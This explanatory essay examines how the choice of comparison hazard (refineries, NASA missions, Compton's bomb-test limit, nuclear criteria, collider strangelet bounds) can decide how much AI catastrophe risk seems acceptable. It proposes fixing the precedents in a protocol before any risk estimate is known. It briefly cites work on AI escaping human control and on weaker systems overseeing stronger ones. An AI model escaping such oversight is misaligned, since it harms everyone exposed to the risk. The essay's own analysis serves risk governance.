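# Guarding against cherry-picked precedents when setting how much AI catastrophe risk to accept

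## How precedents are used to set a tolerance for AI risk

Many researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills very large numbers of people or, at the extreme, everyone. Nobody can show that the chance is zero, so the question is how much of that risk to accept. People often try to answer it by taking the level of risk that society accepts from an existing danger, such as nuclear power or crewed spaceflight, and applying it to AI. The existing danger is called a precedent, or comparison hazard. An official risk limit from another field can also serve as a precedent.

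People use precedents to set a tolerance for AI risk because older industries have established risk figures and AI mostly does not. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison of safety-critical industries for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan reports that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. AI relies mainly on companies to govern themselves. But the accepted risks in other fields differ by many orders of magnitude, so an advocate who is free to choose the precedent can often determine the resulting tolerance for AI risk, even when acting in good faith.

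### The terms

A risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society, regulator or company is willing to accept. For example, a town may accept a nearby refinery as long as living near it is no more dangerous than driving. A risk threshold expresses that tolerance as a stated limit, usually a probability for a given harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

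A risk estimate is a judgement of how large a risk is, while a risk bound is a claim only that the risk is no larger than some value. Drawing on an American government study, Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, give both for the risk of a reactor core melting. The best estimate is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and the bound is 1 in 2,500 at the 95% confidence level. The estimate meets a threshold of 1 in 10,000 but the bound does not, so a threshold is of little use until someone also decides which of the two to compare with it.

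Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills one given person. For example, a refinery worker might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work this year. Societal risk is the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people, such as a dam failure that drowns a thousand or more. For human extinction the two risks are equal, because an event that kills everyone kills each given person. Limits on individual risk are therefore easy to apply to extinction, but they are misleading there, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from the accident. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would exactly meet the British limit on individual risk, yet with 8 billion people alive it means an average of 800,000 deaths a year.

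A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that it can offer a model to the public because tests show the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

### Refineries, astronauts and the atom bomb

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* relies mostly on industrial precedents. Its writer used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, but it belongs to a series that presents only its individual writers' views.

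The engineer begins with refineries, where the highest risk that companies routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. As a sanity check, the engineer notes that the average American has about the same yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts much more, a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The strictest precedent in the essay comes from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would not accept more than a 3 in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. For AI, the engineer uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction, and concludes that a mature industry facing that risk would halt at once. The engineer's remedy is an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

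Taken at face value, 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's figure, 500 times the refinery figure and only 14 times NASA's. The engineer acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the survey figure covers a whole field, not one project in one year, and because the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. Spread evenly over twenty years, a 5% risk comes to about 1 in 390 a year, which is still 26 times the refinery figure but is below NASA's limit for one mission. Defending AI development on the grounds that a year of it is safer than a trip to space would be arithmetically correct but a poor comparison, because astronauts know the odds and volunteer, while an AI catastrophe would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

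The refinery figure also can't be compared directly with the driving figure, because it is the chance that a hazard kills somebody on the site rather than one person's own chance of death. If 500 workers share the exposure equally, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death gives each of them a 1 in 5 million chance from that hazard. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that it ignores how risks add up or divide across workers.

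None of this justifies a 5% risk of extinction to anyone who thinks consent matters. The choice of precedent hardly changes the verdict when the estimated risk from AI is far above every plausible precedent, but it matters more when the estimate falls among them. If the estimate were 1 in 10,000, AI would pass NASA's standard, match the refinery's and exceed Compton's limit by a factor of 33, so the verdict would depend entirely on which standard people had agreed to use.

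Compton also appears in a proposal by Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT. Tegmark wants companies to calculate the danger from a highly advanced AI before they build it, and his own estimate is 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He and his colleagues call the chance that an all-powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant", according to the news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Engels, Baek and colleagues including Tegmark, offers a framework for calculating the probability that weaker AI systems can successfully supervise stronger ones.

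Tegmark asks for an estimate, not a threshold, but the name "Compton constant" still suggests a very strict threshold, whether Compton's figure was 3 in a million, as MIRI has it, or slightly less than 1 in 3 million, as in the press reports. The bomb test supports a strict threshold because it exposed the whole world to the risk without asking. It is a poor precedent for AI in another respect, because the physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the risk, while any estimate for loss of control depends on contestable models of systems that do not yet exist. A company could therefore meet Tegmark's demand by publishing a small percentage and still have shown very little about the actual risk.

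### Starr's two numbers

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, also use a nuclear precedent, but they distrust the talk of extinction that motivates the other two arguments. Their 2025 paper for the AI Now Institute is mainly about military uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations use a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify loosening established safety limits. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis who worked during an actual arms race. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that foundation models in defence and other safety-critical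 systems must meet the thresholds that already apply there.

Khlaaf and Myers West quote Starr's proposal for nuclear power as an example of such a threshold. It sets an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year (1 in 10,000) and a design target of 10⁻⁸, which they give as 0.1 deaths a year per million people. The last two figures do not agree, since 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. They copied the figures correctly, and the mismatch is in the abstract of Starr's *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981). The abstract adds that the target is about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. The target would then be 10⁻⁸ if the natural risk is 1 in a million a year, or 0.1 per million if it is 1 in 100,000. A precedent can thus be ambiguous by a factor of ten in its original source, before anyone applies it to AI.

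The gap between Starr's limit and Starr's target is far larger, a factor of 10,000 if the exponent is right. Starr intended it as a margin for uncertainty. Engineers design to the stricter number so that the real risk probably stays under the looser one even if their calculations are badly off. Quoted without that explanation, either number can pass for "the nuclear standard". Starr also proposed compensating people who live near a plant, because the danger was mostly local. Such compensation has no obvious counterpart for an AI system whose failures could hurt people anywhere, so 10⁻⁴ looks more lenient when applied to AI than to a nuclear plant.

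The precedents in these arguments differ in much more than their numbers.

| Precedent | Accepted or proposed level | Unit | Who bears the risk | Consent and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery hazard | about 1 in 10,000 | one death on site, per year | workers | they take the job and its pay |
| NASA crewed mission | 1 in 270 | loss of the crew, per mission | a few astronauts | informed volunteers who value the work |
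| Compton's bomb test | 3 in a million, or less | one event | everyone alive | nobody asked them |
| Starr's upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | per person, per year | mostly people near the plant | local compensation, under Starr's proposal |
| Starr's design target | 1 in 100 million (by the exponent) | per person, per year | the same people | the same |

Some advocates of caution collect thresholds from many engineering fields and argue that a danger to all of humanity should meet a stricter limit than a bridge or a dam. These thresholds can look very different until they are converted to the same unit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to 1 in a billion per flight-hour, which is 3 in a million a year for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. The American bridge code aims at a failure chance of about 2 in 10,000 over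 a bridge's 75-year life, which is also about 3 in a million a year. Collecting many thresholds makes cherry-picking harder than citing a single figure, but the compiler still chooses which ones to include, and a table built only from design codes would leave out the risks that people knowingly run.

### Precedents that favour AI

People who want AI to look acceptable have the same freedom, and can use it to compare AI with the people it replaces. An AI system that makes mistakes no more often than human drivers, clerks or analysts seems to add no danger. Khlaaf and Myers West report that some people want average human performance to be the only measure of acceptable risk. They reject this because AI systems fail differently from humans and less predictably, and they argue that the ordinary standards for safety-critical technology should apply whether or not the system does a human's job.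 Their objection is strongest for rare, severe failures, which an average error rate can hide.

Expertise alone did not settle how much risk the nuclear industry should accept. After an American advisory committee called for numerical safety goals in 1979, laboratories, reactor vendors, universities and public interest groups submitted proposals. In a review for RAND, Solomon and Nelson examined about 90 criteria from the preceding decade and found that they often differed by orders of magnitude but had equally plausible justifications. Some criteria with identical numbers were based on quite different reasoning. Solomon and Nelson then built a hybrid, which put the acceptable chance of a core melt between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. They grouped the criteria they judged best and discarded outliers much more than an order of magnitude away, a method they called "simple and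 highly subjective". People setting a tolerance for AI risk have much less to go on than the nuclear industry, which had operating reactors and detailed engineering models.

### What AI developers state today

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems mostly express their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. One example is the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk. It shows that a harm is possible, but the likelihood also depends on circumstances outside the model, including who is trying to misuse it.

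Many developers also judge their systems by marginal risk, which is how much risk a new system adds relative to some baseline. The idea has respectable uses, such as the rule in European transport regulation that a new system should introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers, however, choose among several baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. Each baseline is in effect a precedent, and some of them change over time. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release seems to add only a little risk while the total grows unnoticed. If ten models in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, the last carries about 2.6 times the original risk.

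*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the rest scored below 10%. Several policies described the harms they were meant to prevent. xAI specified more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's definition of severe harm began at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company combined severity with likelihood, so an outsider could not compare any of these tolerances with a refinery's 1 in 10,000.

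No company documented how it had arrived at its tolerance. Almost all the scores for seeking outside guidance and for justifying departures from industry norms were 0%. Stelling and colleagues also found marginal-risk clauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its own required safeguards if another developer had reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. The assessment covers only written commitments, so a company with careful private practices could score badly. It also uses Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which was replaced in February 2026.

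While AI developers don't state how much catastrophe risk they would accept, other people will set the number using whichever precedent suits them. Three safeguards could limit this. The first is to publish a dated protocol that fixes the precedents, unit conversions and decision rule before anyone knows the AI risk estimate. The second is to convert several precedents to the same unit and report the full range of thresholds they imply, instead of one convenient figure. The third is adversarial selection, in which people with conflicting interests nominate precedents and challenge each other's nominations.

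## What happened when collider physicists judged the risk before agreeing a standard

In 1999, physicists had to decide whether a new particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. They calculated upper limits on the risk first, then argued about how low those limits had to be for the risk to be acceptable. Their dispute is the clearest documented case of experts judging a catastrophe risk without an agreed standard.

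The accelerator was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, which smashes gold nuclei together. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's worry that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not the danger, but that the collisions might conceivably produce strangelets, a hypothetical kind of matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that his attempt to calm one fear seems to have started another. The *Sunday Times* soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the article mentioned that Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed a committee to investigate. Wilczek was one of its four members.

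Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, while a strangelet would also contain strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. The committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), gave theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. Small strangelets should fall apart, hot collisions are unlikely to produce them, and a stable one would almost certainly have a positive charge, which would make it harmless. The committee thought these reasons were sufficient, but it also looked for evidence that relied less on theory, and the disputed numbers came from that evidence.

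### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

The Moon has no atmosphere, so heavy nuclei from space have been hitting its surface for about 5 billion years. Busza and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei had struck lunar iron about 10²⁸ times, while RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If the collisions on the Moon made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist.

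The comparison is inexact because on the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so a strangelet would fly off at high speed and probably break up in the soil, while RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The committee therefore calculated several bounds on the chance of catastrophe during a ten-year run, using different assumptions. In the revised version of its report, they range from about 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 50 billion). The lowest bound assumes that iron is as good as gold for making strangelets and that energies below RHIC's are enough. When the committee required gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy, the bound was 1, so the Moon's survival provided no reassurance.

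Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided the problem of fast strangelets by looking at nuclei that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would stay where they formed until the surrounding gas became a star, then consume the star in something like a supernova. From the observed rate of supernovae, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, that gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 50 million) over ten years. Their bound for a slower destruction of the Earth was 100 times weaker. The Busza group later pointed out that this argument had a gap too, because a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay in space before any star formed.

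### "A comfortable margin of error"

Both groups judged their bounds low enough without saying what would have been too high. Dar and colleagues called theirs "a safe and stringent upper bound" and concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year would allow an average of one dangerous strangelet over that time, which would mean a 63% chance of destroying the planet.

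They were more cautious about ALICE, a similar experiment planned for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory where all three worked. The same reasoning gave ALICE a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller, and they advised improving the limits. By their scaling, the bound for ALICE was about 1 in 10,000 a year. They evidently had a threshold in mind between that figure and 2 × 10⁻⁹ but never stated it.

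The Busza group wrote in its original report that two of its weaker lunar calculations still left "a comfortable margin of error". The report gave the expected number of strangelets on the Moon but not the chance of catastrophe. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, converted these figures to probabilities in *A critical look at catastrophe risk assessments* (2000) and found that the weaker bound was about 1 in 10,000. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of that size means an average of 600,000 deaths.

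In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how the committee had gone wrong. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the committee's figures the Moon would have produced about 10,000 of them, and its survival would be almost impossible. But if the chance at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance (1/e) of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC, but it is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

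After criticism, the committee recalculated its bounds and withdrew its judgements about them. Its members wrote in the revised report that they "do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit", and they thanked Kent for correspondence on risk analysis. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent wrote that they "shift their ground considerably". That September, he noted that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version. The committee was right to withdraw a judgement it couldn't support, but the laboratory then had bounds but no standard to compare them with. RHIC began operating in 2000.

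### Kent's five standards

Kent asked what bound on the risk would be low enough to show, without theoretical arguments, that running RHIC was acceptable. He tested each bound by treating it as the actual risk, even though he thought the real risk might well be zero. If people would refuse to go ahead knowing that the risk was 1 in 50 million, then a bound of 1 in 50 million isn't low enough.

The loosest standard Kent discussed is Compton's 3 × 10⁻⁶. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton about the atom bomb. According to her, he said the calculated risk was slightly below his limit. Kent could not see how anyone could have calculated such a figure, since the definitive Los Alamos analysis contains no probabilities. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division there, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability. AI Impacts' *When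 scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes him as saying that igniting the atmosphere "is simply impossible". Compton did not correct Buck's article in the three years before his death, so Kent inferred that he did regard about three in a million as the borderline, but admitted that this inference might be wrong.

People who cite Compton are therefore relying on a second-hand report of a threshold, attached to a risk estimate that was probably never made. The press version mentioned earlier, slightly less than 1 in 3 million, looks like a garbled form of Buck's sentence and is about nine times stricter. Compton also thought he was racing the Nazis, which is a stronger reason to take a risk than curiosity about particle physics. Even so, his limit is stricter than some now proposed for AI. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his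 own limit "might be as high as" 2%, nearly 7,000 times Compton's, if humanity got the answers to its greatest questions in return.

The second standard is the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, a yearly chance of 10⁻⁸. Such an impact might not kill everyone, so Kent put the natural extinction risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year and used the lower figure for the test. People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed versions of the test as a way to justify the RHIC bounds. Kent cites a Brookhaven memo from February 2000, months after both groups had published their bounds.

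A stricter standard is fewer than one expected death. With 6 billion people alive, this means the chance of catastrophe over the whole run must be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dar's main bound allows 120 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody would let RHIC run if a radiation leak were certain to kill 120 members of the public, and he argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number. He wanted expected deaths to be well below one before calling the risk negligible.

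Kent took his fourth standard from British rules on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below 10⁻⁶ a year. An accident covered by the rules would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as representative. To apply the limit to the whole world, he needed a severity scaling rule, which converts a threshold for a small accident into one for a larger accident. His rule kept the expected number of deaths the same. Six billion deaths is about a billion times as many as five, so the limit becomes about a billion times stricter, or about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

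The strictest standard also counts people who have not been born. Kent assumed that 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time, each for 100 years, for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, about 10 million times the present population, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He found some support in the board's guidelines, which call for future people to get at least as much protection as those alive now. But he conceded that the argument would not persuade anyone who thinks killing everybody is little worse than killing almost everybody. The limit is also extremely sensitive to the assumed number of future people. AI Impacts cites an analysis that puts the possible number between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴, which under Kent's rule would give limits of about 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁵⁹ a year.

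| Standard | Limit | Dar's main bound in the same unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for one event | 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the run | passes by a factor of 150 |
| Asteroid test, higher estimate | 10⁻⁸ a year | 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year | passes by a factor of 5 |
| Asteroid test, as Kent stated it | 10⁻⁹ a year | 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year | fails by a factor of 2 |
| Fewer than one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the run | 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the run | fails by a factor of 120 |
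| UK radiation policy, scaled up | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year | fails by a factor of 2 million |
| The same, with future lives | 10⁻²² a year | 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year | fails by a factor of 20 trillion |

The limits span about 16 orders of magnitude, and Dar's bound falls near the lenient end. On the asteroid test, a supporter and an opponent of RHIC could cite the same asteroid and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they assumed the impact would kill everyone. The Busza group's weakest revised bound, 10⁻⁵, exceeds every limit in the table, including Compton's. Its strictest bound, 2 × 10⁻¹¹, allows an average of 0.12 deaths, which is below one but still too close to one for Kent. It also exceeds the scaled radiation limit by a factor of about 2,000.

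### Why Kent rejected the asteroid test

Kent reported that many thoughtful people find the asteroid test reasonable and many others find it irrational. He sided with the second group, because an unavoidable danger doesn't normally entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one. Everybody now alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that this number was negligible compared with natural deaths. The asteroid risk also isn't strictly unavoidable, because scientists were already considering ways to detect and deflect large asteroids. If people think that risk is worth reducing, they have not accepted its present level.

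The test also treats each project separately, so a thousand projects that each add 10⁻⁹ a year would all pass, even though together they would multiply the natural risk a thousandfold. A risk of 10⁻⁹ a year is far too small to influence any ordinary decision about one person's safety, but for 6 billion people it means an average of six deaths a year, which makes its small size a less persuasive defence of the test. Kent argued that nobody can legitimately use the test to justify a risk of catastrophe until most people accept it, though he did not dismiss it outright.

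### Benefits and impossible standards

One objection to Kent's stricter limits is that they ignore benefits. No risk is worth taking for nothing, so a limit based only on deaths will always look too severe. Kent partly agreed, since RHIC might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Weighing risks against benefits might therefore support a looser limit. But the physicists had called the risk negligible. Benefits can justify taking a risk but don't make it negligible, and the public could have debated whether they justified this one.

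Another objection is that limits of 10⁻¹⁵ would stop much of ordinary life as well as colliders. Kent wanted to see actual examples before worrying about this. He thought physicists could have lowered the RHIC bounds considerably with more theoretical work and a cautious set of early experiments, and he accepted that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen. In an early version of his paper, he also remarked that computer storage already had error rates below 10⁻¹⁵, a weak comparison that he left out of the final version. Engineers can measure an error rate by writing huge amounts of data and counting the mistakes, but nobody can measure the risk of destroying the Earth through repeated trials. Showing that such a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵ requires an argument whose own chance of being wrong is that small, and hardly any argument in science is so reliable. The objection is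 therefore stronger than Kent allowed, at least against his two strictest limits.

Some people also told Kent that survival isn't everything, since individuals happily take risks for pleasure. He replied that human life is the most widely shared value, and that people would have to agree on any other value before basing a policy on it.

### The critic also chose afterwards

Kent published in September 2000, when he already knew the bounds he was judging. He was more open than the physicists because he set out several standards, including one that Dar's bound passes easily. But his preferred precedent still involved choices he could have made differently. The radiation board also had an outer limit of 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times looser than the one he used, and he chose the figure of five deaths himself. His first version gave no time period for the 10⁻¹⁵ limit, while the final version made it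 a yearly limit, a tenfold difference for a ten-year run.

The severity scaling rule matters much more than any of these. The board's limit protects individuals, so someone could apply it directly and demand only that each person's risk stay below 10⁻⁶ a year. Dar's bound is 500 times below that limit, and 50,000 times below Starr's upper limit for nuclear power, 10⁻⁴ per person per year. Kent had a good reason not to read the rule that way, since it would allow an average of 6,000 deaths a year, but a defender of RHIC could have quoted the same regulator and number. Changing the industry would have made less difference. The refinery figure of one death in 10,000 years, scaled up by Kent's rule, gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, which Dar's bound also fails to meet. Critics who choose the scaling rule after seeing the result have as much freedom as defenders do in choosing the precedent.

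The numbers also changed as people copied them. Kent's paper gave the Busza group's weakest bound as twice its actual value for about fifteen years, until a reader queried the figure and Kent corrected it. AI Impacts correctly writes the revised figure as 10⁻⁵ but describes it in words as one in ten thousand, which is ten times too high.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Kent proposed a different order of work. Policy would be more rational and would deserve more public trust, he wrote in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, "if acceptable risk bounds were generally agreed ahead of time". Researchers would then investigate, well before any risky experiment, whether they could guarantee those bounds, and the debate would include experts with no stake in the outcome. (He separately proposed a devil's advocate team.)

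CERN had time to follow this advice before it started the LHC in 2008. Its management asked for a safety study, which Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) published as *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*. Most of that group worked outside CERN. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated the study, and four of the five physicists who wrote it belonged to CERN's theory division. CERN's Council then wanted an independent opinion, and five other physicists examined the review's conclusions, according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*.

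The 2008 review by Ellis and colleagues did not say how small a risk would have to be to count as acceptable. It calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. It concluded, as the 2003 group had, that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

Physicists who think a disaster is impossible may see no need for a threshold, but they still need a way to decide how far to trust the argument for impossibility. For black holes, physicists revised that argument twice in nine years, although each new version supported the same conclusion and the 2008 case was stronger. In 1999 Busza and colleagues called it "a pipe dream" that gravity could become important in accelerator collisions in the foreseeable future. By 2008 Ellis and colleagues had to consider theories with extra dimensions, in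 which the LHC might make microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a 2003 study relied on such black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation, which physicists widely expect but had not observed directly. The 2008 case added evidence from old, dense stars, which cosmic rays would have destroyed long ago if stable black holes of the dangerous kind existed.

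Ellis and colleagues planned an early check on strangelets. They expected the first thousand heavy-ion collisions to be enough for an initial test of the model behind their safety argument. Kent had wanted a similarly cautious start at RHIC, but nobody had agreed how much risk would be too much if the model failed.

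## Writing the protocol: what to fix before the AI risk estimate is known

Kent's remedy for the collider dispute was to agree on an acceptable risk before arguing about the actual one. For AI, a protocol published before anyone knows the risk estimate could do the same. No AI rule or standard appears to require such a protocol, but companies in many industries already compare risk estimates with predefined thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose that AI developers try this too. They argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a threshold chosen in advance can prevent this. But whoever chooses the threshold can still pick a convenient precedent to justify it, so the protocol also has to fix the reasoning behind the threshold.

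### Eighteen answers to one question

Suppose a developer without a protocol wants to know how much catastrophe risk is tolerable. It could state the limit per year, as nuclear regulators do; per release, much as American regulators limit the risk of each rocket launch; or over a system's lifetime, as in the American bridge code. To convert a limit for small accidents into one for large accidents, it could count every death equally, or penalise large accidents slightly or heavily. It could accept only official limits as precedents, or also count risks that people run in practice.

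Three units, three scaling rules and two inclusion rules give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 analyses, each of which a competent analyst could defend. Regulators often publish both a limit above which they reject a risk and a lower limit below which they stop worrying about it. Choosing between those limits doubles the count to 36, and choosing between the strictest result and the median doubles it again to 72. A developer could run all 72 and publish the most convenient one without saying anything false.

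### Step 1: The decision and the harm

The writers first name the decision, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, and then the harm. One developer's policy only implied how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues advised the developer to state the highest probability and severity it would accept for each kind of risk, separately from the capability levels that serve as warning signs.

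A narrow definition of the harm makes a threshold easier to meet, because it leaves out some of the ways people could die. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter threshold for a narrower harm. American launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later merged these into a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum. A developer that allows 1 in a million each for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control has accepted 3 in a million in total, and it could accept more by dividing the list further.

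A twelve-month time limit fits a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to build. Counting only a model's direct effects keeps the analysis manageable, but it leaves out indirect deaths and so makes the risk limit easier to meet.

For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the risk that AI adds. They want that limit in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Setting such a limit requires an estimate of the existing danger. Making that estimate first doesn't compromise the protocol, because its writers still don't know how much risk AI adds.

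### Step 2: The unit

Yearly limits are easiest to compare with those in other industries, but an average over the year can hide short periods of much higher risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1998) gave the example of temporary reactor configurations during shutdown and suggested they might need their own goal. An AI model might be most dangerous in the weeks after release, before its developer has fixed the flaws that users find.

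A limit per release fits the decision a developer makes. But a company that releases six models a year at 1 in a million each accepts 6 in a million a year, so this unit allows more total risk to companies that release more often. A lifetime limit covers harms that develop slowly, but the writers have to guess how long people will use the system.

Limits on individual risk are misleading for smaller catastrophes as well as for extinction. An event that kills one million of the world's 8 billion people has a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing any given person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests that an industry should not impose a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year on any member of the public. Used alone, that limit would permit an 80% chance every year of an event that kills a million people.

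The writers must also decide whether the limit covers one model, one developer or the whole industry. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a Dutch method that divides a national limit among sites. The Dutch limit for a hazardous installation corresponds to a national limit shared by 1,000 sites. With only ten sites, the formula would allow each 100 times as much risk. A developer that copies the limit for one factory therefore copies an assumption about the number of factories. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, which supports a limit for the whole industry, although a single company can promise to control only its own share.

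### Step 3: The precedents and the rules for including them

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose a limit by looking at the risks people already run, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries. Official limits are attractive precedents because an accountable body published them, but a long list of them may contain few independent judgements. For example, the Dutch nuclear limit is 10⁻⁵/N² a year for an accident with 10N deaths, and the Dutch limit for hazardous installations is 10⁻³/n² a year for n deaths. The two formulas are equivalent, and for 100 deaths both give 1 in 10 million a year.

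Some official limits are also less neutral than they look. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of it is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on ministers' judgement that the risk from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames was "just tolerable" after improvements. The government already had risk reports when it made that judgement. HSE also warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for burst dams or crushes in stadiums. Anyone who uses it for AI should repeat that warning in the protocol.

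A risk limit based on comparison with a competing technology also depends on which competitor is chosen. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee proposed trial safety goals that compared nuclear power with coal, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The committee proposed to reject any nuclear plant that caused more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and set a goal of fewer than two. Comparing nuclear power with a cleaner technology than coal would have justified a stricter limit.

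Several kinds of precedent are harder to classify, and reasonable people disagree about whether to include them.

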